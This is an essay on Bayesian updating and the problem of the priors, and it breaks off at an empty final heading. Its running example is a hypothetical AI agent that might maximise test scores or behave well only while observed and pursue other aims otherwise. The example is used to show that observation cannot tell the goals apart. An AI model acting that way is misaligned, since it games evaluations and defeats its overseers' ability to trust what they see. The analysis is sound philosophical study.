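# When repeated Bayesian updating from arbitrary priors justifies confidence

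## How repeated updating works and why it seems to justify confidence

In Bayesian updating, a reasoner expresses degrees of belief in a set of hypotheses as probabilities and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule after every observation. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on the subject appeared in 1763. Statisticians use it to estimate quantities, and philosophers in the field of Bayesian epistemology use it to model how a rational person should respond to evidence.

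Many rounds of updating can move someone from mild opinions to near certainty. Hypotheses that fit the observations well gain probability, those that fit badly lose it, and eventually one hypothesis may have almost all of it. But the starting probabilities may have been little more than guesses. If nobody could defend them, is the final certainty justified? The question is hardest when several hypotheses fit every observation equally well, as hypotheses about an agent's purposes often do.

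### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

The probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before taking a given piece of evidence into account is the prior. The posterior is its probability once the evidence is in. To get from one to the other the reasoner needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. (The word trips people up. A likelihood is a probability of the evidence, and a hypothesis can have a very high likelihood while being very improbable.)

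James Hawthorne's *Inductive Logic* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a blood test. The test comes out positive for 99% of people who have HIV and 5% of people who don't, and these percentages are the likelihoods of a positive result under the two hypotheses. If one in ten people in the patient's group has HIV, a positive result raises the probability that the patient is infected from 0.10 to 0.69. If only one in a thousand has it, the same result raises the probability from 0.001 to about 0.02.

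Bayes' rule produces those figures. Write P(H | E) for the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their priors. For the low-risk patient P(E) is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999, or about 0.051. Nearly all of that comes from false positives, which is why the posterior stays so low.

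Bayes' rule is a theorem relating the probabilities a reasoner holds at a single moment. Updating on evidence requires a further principle, conditionalization, under which a reasoner who learns E and nothing else should set the new probability of H equal to the old probability of H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps. The reasoner first sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they add to one, and finally recalculates the probability of each broader claim by adding up the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. Because the factor is common, a reasoner who was twice as confident in one possibility as in another stays twice as confident if both are compatible with the evidence.

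The best-known defence of these rules appeals to betting. Someone whose probability for a claim is 0.75 and for its negation 0.30 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so this person is certain to spend $105 and get $100 back. Philosophers have extended the argument to changes of probability over time, where it supports conditionalization. Others object that losing money is a practical fault, not an error of reasoning, and have tried to show instead that breaking the rules makes beliefs less accurate. Even if some argument of this type works, it requires only that a reasoner's probabilities be consistent with one another. Many different sets of priors meet that requirement, so Bayesians still dispute what else, if anything, should constrain them.

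### The odds form and a warped coin

The awkward term in Bayes' rule is P(E). To calculate it, a reasoner has to know how probable the evidence was under every alternative, including alternatives nobody has thought of. Comparing hypotheses two at a time gets round the problem. Write the rule once for H₁ and once for H₂, divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

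Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The evidence affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio, so if two people agree on the likelihoods but end up with different odds, they must have started with different odds.

Hawthorne's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that it is warped and has a three-quarters chance of heads. Each head is two-thirds as probable on the fair coin as on the warped one, and each tail is twice as probable, so the likelihood ratio of fair to warped is (2/3)⁷² × 2²⁸, or about 0.000056. If someone initially thought the coin was a hundred times more likely to be fair than warped, their odds would go from 100 to 1 in favor of "fair" to roughly 178 to 1 against. If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability that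 the coin is fair drops from 99% to a little over half a percent.

The prior still mattered somewhat, since someone who began with odds of a million to one for "fair" would favour it at about 56 to 1 after the same tosses. Strong refutation is also not absolute refutation, as Hawthorne puts it. Here, eight more tails in a row would raise the odds for "fair" from 0.0056 to about 1.4 (0.0056 × 2⁸), putting it slightly ahead again.

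### One observation after another

That calculation used all hundred tosses at once. Updating after each toss would have given the same answer. This follows from the chain rule of probability, under which the probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

Call the two observations E₁ and E₂. After E₁ the reasoner multiplies the prior odds of H₁ to H₂ by P(E₁ | H₁) / P(E₁ | H₂). The result serves as the prior odds for the next round, in which the reasoner multiplies by P(E₂ | H₁ and E₁) / P(E₂ | H₂ and E₁). But by the chain rule

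P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁) = P(E₁ and E₂ | H)

so the two ratios multiply into a single likelihood ratio for both observations. The same goes for a third observation or a thousandth, and the order makes no difference either, because "E₁ and E₂" is the same evidence as "E₂ and E₁".

The course notes *Sequential Bayesian Updating* work through an example in which a coin has a 10% chance of being biased. If biased, it has an 80% chance of landing heads; otherwise it is fair. It lands heads ten times. Updating once on all ten heads gives a probability of about 0.924 that the coin is biased. If we update after each head instead, each one multiplies the odds of bias by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The odds start at 1 to 9, pass even at the fifth head, and reach about 12 to 1 at the tenth, which is the same probability of 0.924. Updating in steps lets the reasoner stop at any point and act on the current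 probability, but the repetition doesn't add any justification. Someone who has updated a thousand times has the same probability that a single update on all the data would have given, and the original prior is still a factor in it.

When updating step by step, it's easy to forget that the second likelihood is P(E₂ | H and E₁), which is conditional on the earlier evidence as well as the hypothesis. Multiplying the plain likelihoods is legitimate only when the observations are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once the hypothesis is fixed, one result has no bearing on the next. Tosses of a coin with a known bias meet this condition, but repeated blood tests may not. Suppose the low-risk patient, whose probability of infection is now 0.02, takes the HIV test again and gets a second positive. If the two results are independent given the patient's condition, the probability rises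 to about 0.28. But if false positives come from some harmless peculiarity of a person's blood, so that the second result always repeats the first, then the second positive was certain whether or not the patient has HIV. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability should stay at 0.02. Someone who ignored this dependence could keep repeating the test and become almost certain of an infection based on one ambiguous result.

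### Four goals for an AI agent

The coin is a friendly case, because its two hypotheses lead to different expectations about every toss. Things look different when the hypotheses concern an agent's goal. Suppose an AI agent has exactly one of four goals:

- A: do what users ask.
- B: maximise its scores on tests.
- C: win people's approval.
- D: act exactly as an agent with goal A would whenever someone is observing, and pursue something else the rest of the time.

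An observer gives these goals priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The observer then sees the agent pass up an easy way to inflate a test score, which an agent with goal B would never do and which is certain under the other three. Later the agent gives a user some accurate and very unwelcome news. That is impossible for an agent with goal C and certain under A and D. (Real observations are rarely this clean. The stipulation keeps the arithmetic visible.)

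| Goal | Prior | After the first observation | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The first observation had a probability of 0.7, so the observer divides each surviving prior by 0.7, which raises A from 0.4 to 0.57. The second had a probability of 0.5/0.7 given the first, and dividing by that raises A to 0.8. Updating once on both observations also gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

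The observer correctly applied the rules to evidence that eliminated two rivals, and their confidence that the agent does what users ask has doubled. But the odds of A to D stayed at 4 to 1 throughout, because both observations were certain under both goals, so the likelihood ratio was 1 each time.

Suppose a second observer starts with the two priors swapped, so that A is at 0.1 and D at 0.4. The agent behaves the same way, the observer makes the same calculation, and D ends up at 0.8. From the same evidence, the first observer becomes fairly confident that the agent serves its users, and the second that it is only pretending to.

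In this example, both observers learn that the agent has either A or D, whose combined probability rises from 0.5 to 1. But the evidence does not change the ratio between the probabilities of A and D. If the first observer had started with A at 0.495 and D at 0.005, leaving B and C as they were, A would have finished at 0.99. That observer would look nearly certain of A, but the 99 to 1 odds over D would come entirely from the prior. More observations of the same sort would not change these odds, since D by definition matches A in all of them.

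### Cromwell's rule and two kinds of elimination

In the table, the probabilities of B and C fall to exactly zero, while the fair coin's probability fell to about half a percent after the 72 heads. Both count as elimination, but they leave the reasoner in different positions.

Strict elimination happens when the evidence was impossible under the hypothesis. The likelihood is zero, so the posterior is zero, which is the probabilistic version of falsification. Gradual elimination happens when the evidence was possible under the hypothesis but much more probable under a rival. Hawthorne's rewritten version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows how to calculate how much evidence this takes. Suppose a hypothesis starts out at most K times as probable as its rival, and the reasoner wants its posterior below some small number ε. A likelihood ratio of the hypothesis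 to its rival below ε/K is enough. If K is 100 and ε is 0.01, the threshold is 0.0001, and the coin's ratio of 0.000056 is below it.

Evidence can raise a small prior probability, but a prior of zero stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a prior of zero or one to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a probability of one in a million, because someone who gave it zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

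A less exotic case: a stranger owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and tosses three heads. A spectator who gave each coin an equal chance now puts 80% on the double-headed coin. A second spectator, who took it for granted that the stranger would use a fair coin, is still at zero and will be at zero after three thousand heads. These two will never agree, however much evidence they share. (A single tail, of course, would bring the first spectator to zero as well, and rightly.)

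Strict elimination can also put a reasoner in the second spectator's position, because each posterior serves as the next prior. After the first observation, the observer of the AI agent gives goal B a probability of zero and can never raise it, whatever the agent does later. The zero is justified only if an agent with goal B could not have passed up a higher score it had noticed, this agent did notice the opportunity, and the observer read the record correctly. Hawthorne, crediting Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, points out that hypotheses usually imply something observable only together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis and those assumptions jointly. If the observer allows a 1% chance that an agent with goal B would miss the opportunity, the probability of B falls to about 0.4% instead of zero. The difference is negligible for most purposes,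 but it allows a later run of score-chasing to raise the probability of B again.

Gradual elimination is therefore the safer model for most empirical questions, and assigning a likelihood of exactly zero needs a good reason.

### The argument for confidence

Hawthorne opens the newer version of his entry with Sherlock Holmes's remark that once the impossible has been eliminated, whatever remains must be the truth, however improbable. He thinks the remark overstated and the idea behind it basically right. On his more modest version, if rigorous evidence makes every credible alternative highly unlikely by comparison, the remaining hypothesis is very probably true, however implausible it was at first. Spelled out as premises, the argument runs:

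1. The true hypothesis is on the list and has a prior above zero.
2. The reasoner knows the likelihoods, that is, how probable each observation is under each hypothesis.
3. The rival hypotheses predict different observations.
4. Enough evidence has come in.
5. Therefore the high posterior is justified, whatever the prior was.

To get the posterior odds against hypothesis H, we multiply each rival's prior odds against H by the likelihood ratio of the rival to H, then add up the results. The posterior probability of H is 1 / (1 + the posterior odds against H). If the evidence drives every likelihood ratio towards zero, every term in the sum also goes to zero, because each rival's prior odds are multiplied by a tiny number, and the posterior of H approaches one. After the 72 heads, three people who began at 100 to 1 for the fair coin, even odds, and 100 to 1 against it all put its probability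 below 1%, even though their starting odds spanned a factor of ten thousand.

Where its premises hold, this argument answers the complaint that priors are arbitrary. It also explains why Hawthorne emphasizes agreement on likelihoods. He argues that if scientists disagreed widely about what their theories imply for observations, the same result could support one theory for one scientist and its rival for another, and more data would not settle which theory is right. Premise 2 is easy to grant for coins and blood tests but harder for goals, since "wants approval" doesn't specify how often an agent with that goal will flatter someone.

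The argument also depends on the other premises. Premise 1 fails if nobody listed the true hypothesis, and the reasoner's posterior then measures only how the listed hypotheses compare with one another. How much evidence is "enough" in premise 4 depends on the prior, as the million-to-one believer in the fair coin shows. The theorems about convergence to the truth also have conditions.

In the four-goal example, though, the problem is premise 3. Even if the observer has the right list, positive priors, exact likelihoods and unlimited evidence of what the agent does under observation, the likelihood ratio of D to A stays at 1. B and C then contribute 0 to the odds against A, and D contributes 1 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the probability of A is 1/1.25 = 0.8. That figure still depends on the prior odds of 4 to 1 for A over D, which the observer would have to justify separately.

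## Where prior probabilities come from and whether any can be justified

The two observers of the AI agent updated correctly on the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions about goals A and D, so any mistake was in their priors. Philosophers call the question of what makes a prior right or wrong the "problem of the priors."

Priors are sometimes easy to justify. Those in the blood test example were infection rates, which somebody could measure by testing other people. Priors are harder to justify for hypotheses with no such record, like a new physical theory or a claim about the purpose of an unfamiliar kind of agent.

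### Coherence and nothing else

Subjective Bayesians hold that a prior only has to be coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. On this view both observers are rational, and neither started with a better prior.

Coherence and conditionalization alone don't determine how evidence should change our confidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a researcher has seen one hundred black ravens and wonders whether the next one will be black. Conditionalizing on those observations makes this more probable under some coherent priors and less probable under others. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, adds that for any fixed likelihoods, any posterior can be produced by some perversely chosen prior. For example, someone who started with odds of about 17,800 to 1 that the coin was fair would be undecided after it landed heads 72 times in 100.

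The case for subjectivism rests partly on how scientists behave. Belot, in *Objectivity and Bias*, points out that scientists with the same evidence often disagree during scientific revolutions, and that it seems wrong to call one side irrational. Subjective Bayesians can attribute the disagreement to different priors while holding everyone to the same updating rule. But Belot also notes two standard objections. If every coherent prior is acceptable, then patently crazy ones are too. And when scientists argue that some evidence supports a theory, they mean that it really does, and aren't reporting their personal opinions.

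Some subjectivists reply that deductive logic doesn't determine which premises to accept either. That seems a fair description of what the probability calculus can do, but it doesn't help decide when a posterior justifies confidence. A valid argument doesn't justify its conclusion if nobody can defend its premise. Likewise, a posterior calculated from an indefensible prior doesn't justify confidence unless the evidence is strong enough to make the choice of prior unimportant.

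### Spreading probability evenly

Objective Bayesians want priors to be free of bias as well as coherent. Their best-known tool is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them over the others. For a die with six symmetrical faces, it assigns 1/6 to each face, which seems reasonable.

Suppose we know nothing about an agent's goal and want the probability that it is benign. If we divide the possibilities into "benign" and "not benign", the principle of indifference gives a benign goal a probability of 1/2. If we instead list ten goals, one of them benign, it gives 1/10. We are equally ignorant in both cases. The difference also survives updating. If the agent does something nine times as probable under a benign goal as under any alternative, the prior of 1/2 rises to 0.9 and the prior of 1/10 rises to 0.5.

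The same thing happens with exact quantities, not only with vague terms like "goal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Bas van Fraassen in which all we know about a square is that its sides are between 1 and 4 cm long. If we spread our probability evenly over lengths, the probability that the sides are between 1 and 2 cm is 1/3. But the area is between 1 and 16 cm², and sides of 1 to 2 cm correspond to areas of 1 to 4 cm², so if we spread our probability evenly over areas, we get 3/15, or 1/5.

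Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes tried to solve this by looking for symmetries in the problem. If the choice of units shouldn't matter, only ratios should count. Going from 1 to 2 cm doubles the length, and so does going from 2 to 4 cm, so each range gets probability 1/2. Areas give the same answer, since 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 are both quadruplings. Eagle (2023) objects in *Probability and Inductive Logic* that we need substantive knowledge to tell which changes of description leave a problem essentially the same, so the result isn't a prior of pure ignorance. For goals, it's hard to see what would correspond to a change of units.

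Roger White defends the principle differently. The paradox depends on two judgments: that our evidence is symmetrical between equal ranges of length, and that it is symmetrical between equal ranges of area. White argues that at least one of them must be false. If he is right, the paradox doesn't refute the principle. But the principle is then much less useful than it seemed, because before we can use it we have to work out which possibilities our evidence is symmetrical between.

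An even spread of probability can also make learning impossible. Eagle considers a process that produces A or B nine times, with an unknown bias. If all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences are equally probable, then after eight Bs in a row the probability of a ninth is still 1/2, because the two remaining sequences are equally probable. Rudolf Carnap preferred to spread probability evenly over the ten possible totals (no Bs, one B, and so on up to nine), and then evenly over the sequences with each total. The sequence of nine Bs then gets 1/10, while eight Bs followed by an A gets only 1/90, because the 1/10 for a total of eight Bs is divided among nine sequences. After eight Bs the probability of a ninth is therefore 9/10, so this prior, which is also an even spread, does allow learning from the past.

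Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy extends indifference to cases where we know something already. Entropy here measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

We choose the probability assignment with the highest H among all those that fit what we know. Suppose we know only that goals A and B from the earlier example have a combined probability of 0.7. Maximum entropy gives 0.35 each to A and B and 0.15 each to C and D. But if we split A into two versions, "do what users ask now" and "do what users would ask on reflection", then three possibilities share the 0.7 equally, and A's total rises to about 0.47. So maximum entropy takes account of what we know, but its result still depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If nothing we know rules out an even spread, the result is an even spread.

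### Giving simpler hypotheses more weight

Perhaps priors shouldn't be even at all. Scientists tend to prefer a straight line to a complicated curve that fits the data slightly better, and in 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that builds in such a preference. He treated observations as a string of 0s and 1s and asked how short a computer program could produce the string. In Eagle's simplified presentation, the prior probability of a string is the sum of 2 to the minus length over all the programs that produce it. The shortest program contributes the most, so approximately

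P(string) ≈ 2^(−C)

where C is the length of the shortest program in bits. Every extra bit halves the probability. (The 2 comes from coin tossing: the chance that a series of fair tosses spells out one particular program of C bits is 2^(−C).)

Solomonoff's prior picks up patterns that Carnap's misses. After 010101010, Carnap's method gives another 0 a probability of 6/11, because there have been five 0s and four 1s. Most people would expect the alternation to continue (here, with a 1). A reasoner with Solomonoff's prior would too, at least once the string is long enough, because "keep alternating" is a very short program.

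The difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language we write it in. Suppose hypothesis H takes 30 bits to describe in one language and its rival J takes 40. The prior odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of H. If we switch to a language without a short command for H's central idea, H might take 50 bits while J still takes 40. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 against H. The switch lengthened one description by only 20 bits, or two and a half characters of ordinary text, but it changed the relative weight of the two hypotheses by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million.

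Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov had a partial answer. Switching from one universal computer to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, however long the string is, because a universal computer can imitate any other computer if we give it the right instructions. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. But Eagle points out that the constant can be as large as we like, and for strings of the size people deal with, it may outweigh everything else. Solomonoff later described the choice of computer as an opportunity to insert what we already know about the data. That may be good practice, but then that knowledge, rather than simplicity, justifies the prior.

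A related problem is how to encode the world as 0s and 1s. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Eagle's version applies to things that are green and examined before 31 December 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record is the same string of 1s whether 1 stands for "green" or "grue". Solomonoff's prior leads us to expect more 1s in both cases, which means green emeralds in 2031 on the first coding and blue ones on the second. We should use "green", but our reason comes from what we know about colours, not from the string.

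### Norton's case against a neutral start

Norton thinks these failures have a common cause. He imagines ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones, all of which fit the evidence equally well. If we give half the prior probability to each group and spread it evenly within the group, each simple hypothesis gets 0.05, ten times the 0.005 that each complicated one gets. If we instead spread the probability evenly over all 110 hypotheses, the simple ones have no advantage. The probability calculus allows both priors, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside the calculus.

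Norton argues that no system of inductive reasoning can do without outside help, and illustrates this with an art thief. The police know that the thief is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh, and then learn that the city is an Atlantic port, which rules out Pittsburgh. With nothing else to go on, they give each remaining city a probability of 1/3. If they divide each city into ten possible hideouts and treat all the hideouts as equally likely, each city still gets 1/3. But the thief has a friend at police headquarters, who divides Boston into 1,000 hideouts and leaves New York and Philadelphia at ten each. The probability of Boston rises to 1,000/1,020, or 98%. If the friend had divided New York this way instead, the police would be almost sure that the thief was there.

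In any system that needs no outside help, the support that one proposition gives another can depend only on the logical relations between propositions, such as which ones entail which. The most specific possibilities (here, the individual hideouts) all stand in the same logical relations to everything else, so the system has to treat them alike. Support then depends only on how many specific possibilities each proposition covers, and anyone can change those numbers by dividing some possibilities more finely than others. The system can avoid this only by assigning the same limiting degree of support in every case, and then nobody can learn anything from it. Forbidding the police to divide Boston any further would be outside help again, because logic doesn't determine when to stop dividing.

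Norton concludes that inductive reasoning always relies on background facts about the subject. His argument doesn't discredit priors that rest on such facts. A detective who knows that the thief has family in Boston has a good reason to favour Boston, and the infection rate was a good reason for the prior in the blood test. The argument does rule out priors that are supposed to need no particular facts because they are neutral. An observer who prefers A to D by 4 to 1 would therefore have to point to something specific, such as how the agent came to have goals at all, because indifference or simplicity alone wouldn't be enough.

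### Working back from posteriors

All the proposals so far put conditions on priors directly. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, suggests that we first decide what posteriors a reasoner ought to have in various situations. Since conditionalization ties posteriors to priors, any requirement on the posteriors also restricts the priors. Lin calls this forward-looking Bayesianism and traces the idea back to the 1960s.

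A simple example is a norm of open-mindedness that Abner Shimony proposed in 1970. Roughly, every hypothesis we take seriously should have a chance of becoming more probable than its rivals. In Lin's version for two competing hypotheses, each hypothesis H must have some possible evidence E for which P(H | E) > 1/2.

Lin argues that Cromwell's rule, which bans zero priors, is either too strong or too weak. It is too strong if probabilities are ordinary real numbers, because it forbids a prior that statisticians use all the time. That prior spreads probability evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, so each exact bias has a probability of zero.

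Some philosophers therefore allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. In that case the ban is too weak. Suppose we ask whether all ravens are black, and assume that if there are exceptions, we will eventually see one. We give "all black" an infinitesimal probability ε and divide the remaining 1 − ε according to when the first exception turns up, with half on the first raven, a quarter on the second, and so on. After n black ravens, the probability of "all black" is about ε × 2ⁿ. This is still infinitesimal however large n is, so no number of black ravens could make the hypothesis probable, even though its prior was not zero. With an ordinary prior of 0.01, and the other 0.99 divided in the same proportions, its probability would pass one half at the seventh black raven.

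Lin's preferred norms also require convergence to the truth, so in the raven case the probability of the true answer should approach one as the evidence grows. To show what such norms can imply, Lin cites a theorem by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about fitting a curve to noisy data without assuming much about its shape. They considered curves made of flat steps, where model k cuts the horizontal axis into 2ᵏ equal pieces. The theorem concerns priors that reach every region of every model and obey the usual rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. For the posterior to converge to the true curve, whatever that curve is, the prior probabilities of the models must fall faster than 1/k! as k increases. (For k = 10, 1/k! is less than one in three million.) So a requirement on posteriors leads to a strong preference for simpler models. Lin points out that coherence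 doesn't require any such preference and that a flat prior goes against it. I'd qualify the result only by noting that the ranking from simple to complex comes from the choice to build curves out of steps.

One objection to forward-looking norms is that they are redundant, because the priors and conditionalization already determine every posterior. Lin answers that coherence forbids certain combinations of probabilities but doesn't require anyone to have a probability for every hypothesis. A reasoner can begin an inquiry with very few probabilities and use forward-looking norms to choose the rest.

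A more familiar objection, based on Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, is that what someone would believe after seeing a million ravens shouldn't matter now. Lin compares the long run to other thought experiments, such as the brain in a vat, which nobody dismisses for being unrealistic. In the same way, we can judge that someone who had seen an enormous number of ravens, all black, ought to be confident that all ravens are black. Conditionalization then links that imaginary situation to the priors we have today.

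This shows that long-run norms are relevant to present belief, but they constrain it only very loosely. Suppose two people spread their probability over ravens as described above, except that one gives "all black" a prior of 0.01 and the other gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Both will converge to the truth, and Lin's norm of convergence allows both priors. Yet after a hundred black ravens, the first person is almost certain that every raven is black, while the second still gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰ and won't reach one half until the 333rd raven.

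Forward-looking norms also can't settle the prior odds between goals A and D. Those odds stay the same whatever the agent does under observation, so at most one of the two goals can ever have a probability above one half, and no prior satisfies Shimony's norm for both. Lin's general proposal is to require the best kind of convergence that a problem allows. Here that means becoming certain of "A or D", which both observers did.

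### One rational prior or several

Nobody has yet produced a prior that everyone has to accept. Perhaps there is one and we haven't found it. According to the thesis of uniqueness, there is exactly one rational response to any given body of evidence. Permissivists think that there can be several. (Objective Bayesians needn't believe in uniqueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Carnap and Jaynes among those who weren't committed to it.)

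Belot rejects uniqueness but gives what he considers the best motivation for it. Suppose a juror votes to convict because she believes the defendant is guilty, but also thinks it would have been rational to believe the opposite on the same evidence. Then something other than the evidence, such as her upbringing or brain chemistry, must have made the difference. It's hard to see how she could stay confident after noticing that. Eagle discusses a similar case, in which a scientist would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence if she had gone to a different graduate school, and chose her school for reasons unrelated to science.

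Permissivists can reply, as Eagle does, that adopting a standard for weighing evidence means regarding it as a good guide to the truth. The scientist will therefore think that people trained elsewhere have worse standards, though those people may be rational and just unlucky in their training. There is no neutral standpoint from which to compare the two sets of standards, so the existence of the other set is not by itself a reason to give up one's own. Eagle admits that it is still unsettling to think that scientific rationality could involve luck.

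Permissivists can also point to their opponents' poor record. Keynes believed that objective logical relations of probability hold between propositions and that people can, at least sometimes, perceive them. Frank Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive them and suspected that others couldn't either, since they agreed so little about what these relations were.

Belot adds a formal argument about guessing whether the proportion of 0s in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, revealed one digit at a time, settles down to one half. Any finite beginning is compatible with either answer, so every method of guessing fails on some sequences. For any method M and any sequence on which it fails, we can build a better method that gives the right answer for that sequence as long as the digits match it, and copies M as soon as they don't. The new method succeeds wherever M did and also on that sequence.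 Since every method can be improved this way, none is best, and Belot concludes that there can't be a uniquely rational one if rationality means being as reliable as possible. A defender of uniqueness could deny that rationality means this and use some other virtue to select the method. Belot replies that how much reliability is worth giving up for, say, ease of use depends on the reasoner's abilities, so no single trade-off could be right for every possible species.

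Whether the thought "I could just as reasonably have started elsewhere" should make someone less confident depends on where the other starting points lead. With the coin, widely different starting odds led to the same verdict, so another reasonable start would have made no practical difference. With goals A and D, swapping the priors swaps the conclusion. Both observers can then give Eagle's reply, and each can regard the other as rational but unlucky. That may clear them both of irrationality, but it gives a third person deciding whether to rely on the agent no reason to adopt either observer's 0.8.

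Uniqueness wouldn't help this third person much either. Eagle reports that some of its defenders, including White, think there is always one rational response but we can't always tell what it is. If they are right, at most one of the two observers has the correct prior, and the third person still doesn't know which, if either.

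## When evidence overrides the prior

After the coin landed heads 72 times in 100, three people whose starting odds differed by a factor of ten thousand all thought it very unlikely to be fair. Bayesians say that in such cases the priors "wash out". Several theorems give conditions under which this happens, and when those conditions hold, the failure to find a prior everyone has to accept matters much less. But some of the theorems show only that a reasoner will expect to find the truth, which doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

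### What a reasoner expects of herself

Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and updates on each. Let H be a claim about the whole sequence, for example that the proportion of 1s so far will eventually rise above one half and stay there. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) applies a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953 to such cases. Under the theorem's conditions, the reasoner's prior gives probability 1 to the posterior of H approaching 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false. Philosophers call the set of sequences on which this doesn't happen the failure set for H. The set may not be empty, but the prior gives it probability 0.

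The theorem applies only if the complete sequence would settle whether H is true. It also requires the prior to be countably additive. Finite additivity means that if no two claims in a finite list can both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite lists.

The raven example shows why countable additivity matters for learning. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to there being an exception, which might first appear at raven 1, raven 2, and so on. With countable additivity, the probabilities of these first appearances add up to 1/2, so the probability that the first exception comes after raven n shrinks towards zero as n grows. After n black ravens, such a later exception is the only remaining alternative to "all black", so the probability of "all black" approaches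 1. Without countable additivity, the same person may give probability zero to a first exception at any particular raven and still give 1/2 to an exception somewhere. Seeing a thousand black ravens then rules out only possibilities that already had probability zero, and "all black" stays at 1/2 however many black ravens are observed.

Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* traces the convergence result to a more general fact. A reasoner's probability for a claim today equals the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In the four-goal example, the observer gave goal A a probability of 0.4 and expected it to rise to 0.57 (with probability 0.7) or fall to zero, and 0.7 × 0.57 is about 0.4. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and a martingale that stays between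 0 and 1 converges to some value with probability 1. If the observations would eventually settle whether the claim is true, that value is 1 or 0. Otherwise it can lie in between, as when the probability of A reached 0.8 and stayed there.

All these probabilities are the reasoner's own. Someone who starts out certain that a fair coin has a one-third chance of heads meets the conditions of Doob's theorem but will never learn that the coin is fair. Gong and colleagues generalise the point. If a reasoner is certain of H from the start, and considers every finite run of digits possible, she stays certain of H on every sequence, including those on which H is false. Doob's theorem still holds for her, because she gave those sequences probability zero. So the theorem can't justify her confidence unless there is another reason to think her prior didn't exclude the truth.

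### When two reasoners come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 about two people who watch the same data. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain its condition as agreement about which events are possible. More exactly, if Bob gives probability zero to every event that Ann does, he is certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will approach zero. If Ann also gives probability zero to every event that Bob does, she is certain of this too, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains.

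The example of the stranger with two coins shows what can happen when the condition holds in only one direction. One spectator, Ann, gave the fair and the double-headed coin equal chances, while another, Bob, was certain the coin was fair. Bob is therefore certain that a tail will eventually turn up and bring Ann round to his view. If the coin is double-headed, no tail ever comes. Ann becomes almost certain of heads on every toss, and Bob keeps giving it a probability of 1/2.

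The condition is stricter than it looks because it covers events in the infinite long run. Suppose one person is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.50 and another is certain that it is 0.51. Both consider every finite series of tosses possible, but each gives probability zero to the long-run proportion the other expects, and their predictions never get closer. Even someone who spreads her probability evenly over all possible biases doesn't fully merge with the first person. If the coin is fair, her probability for heads on the next toss approaches 1/2, but she always gives probability zero to a long-run proportion of exactly 1/2.

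People can also agree on what will happen without agreeing on why, as the two observers of the AI agent did after they eliminated B and C.

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) proved a result that covers both convergence and merging. They assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal language that includes arithmetic, so the hypotheses can be quite complicated. Their main condition is that the observations "separate" the possibilities, meaning that any two situations the language can describe differ in at least one observation. Each reasoner is then certain that her probability for every sentence will converge to the truth. Two reasoners who give probability zero to the same sentences are also certain that their probabilities will merge. But they are again certain only according to their own priors, and the condition fails for empirically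 equivalent hypotheses such as A and D. The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence might take.

### A theorem that uses no priors

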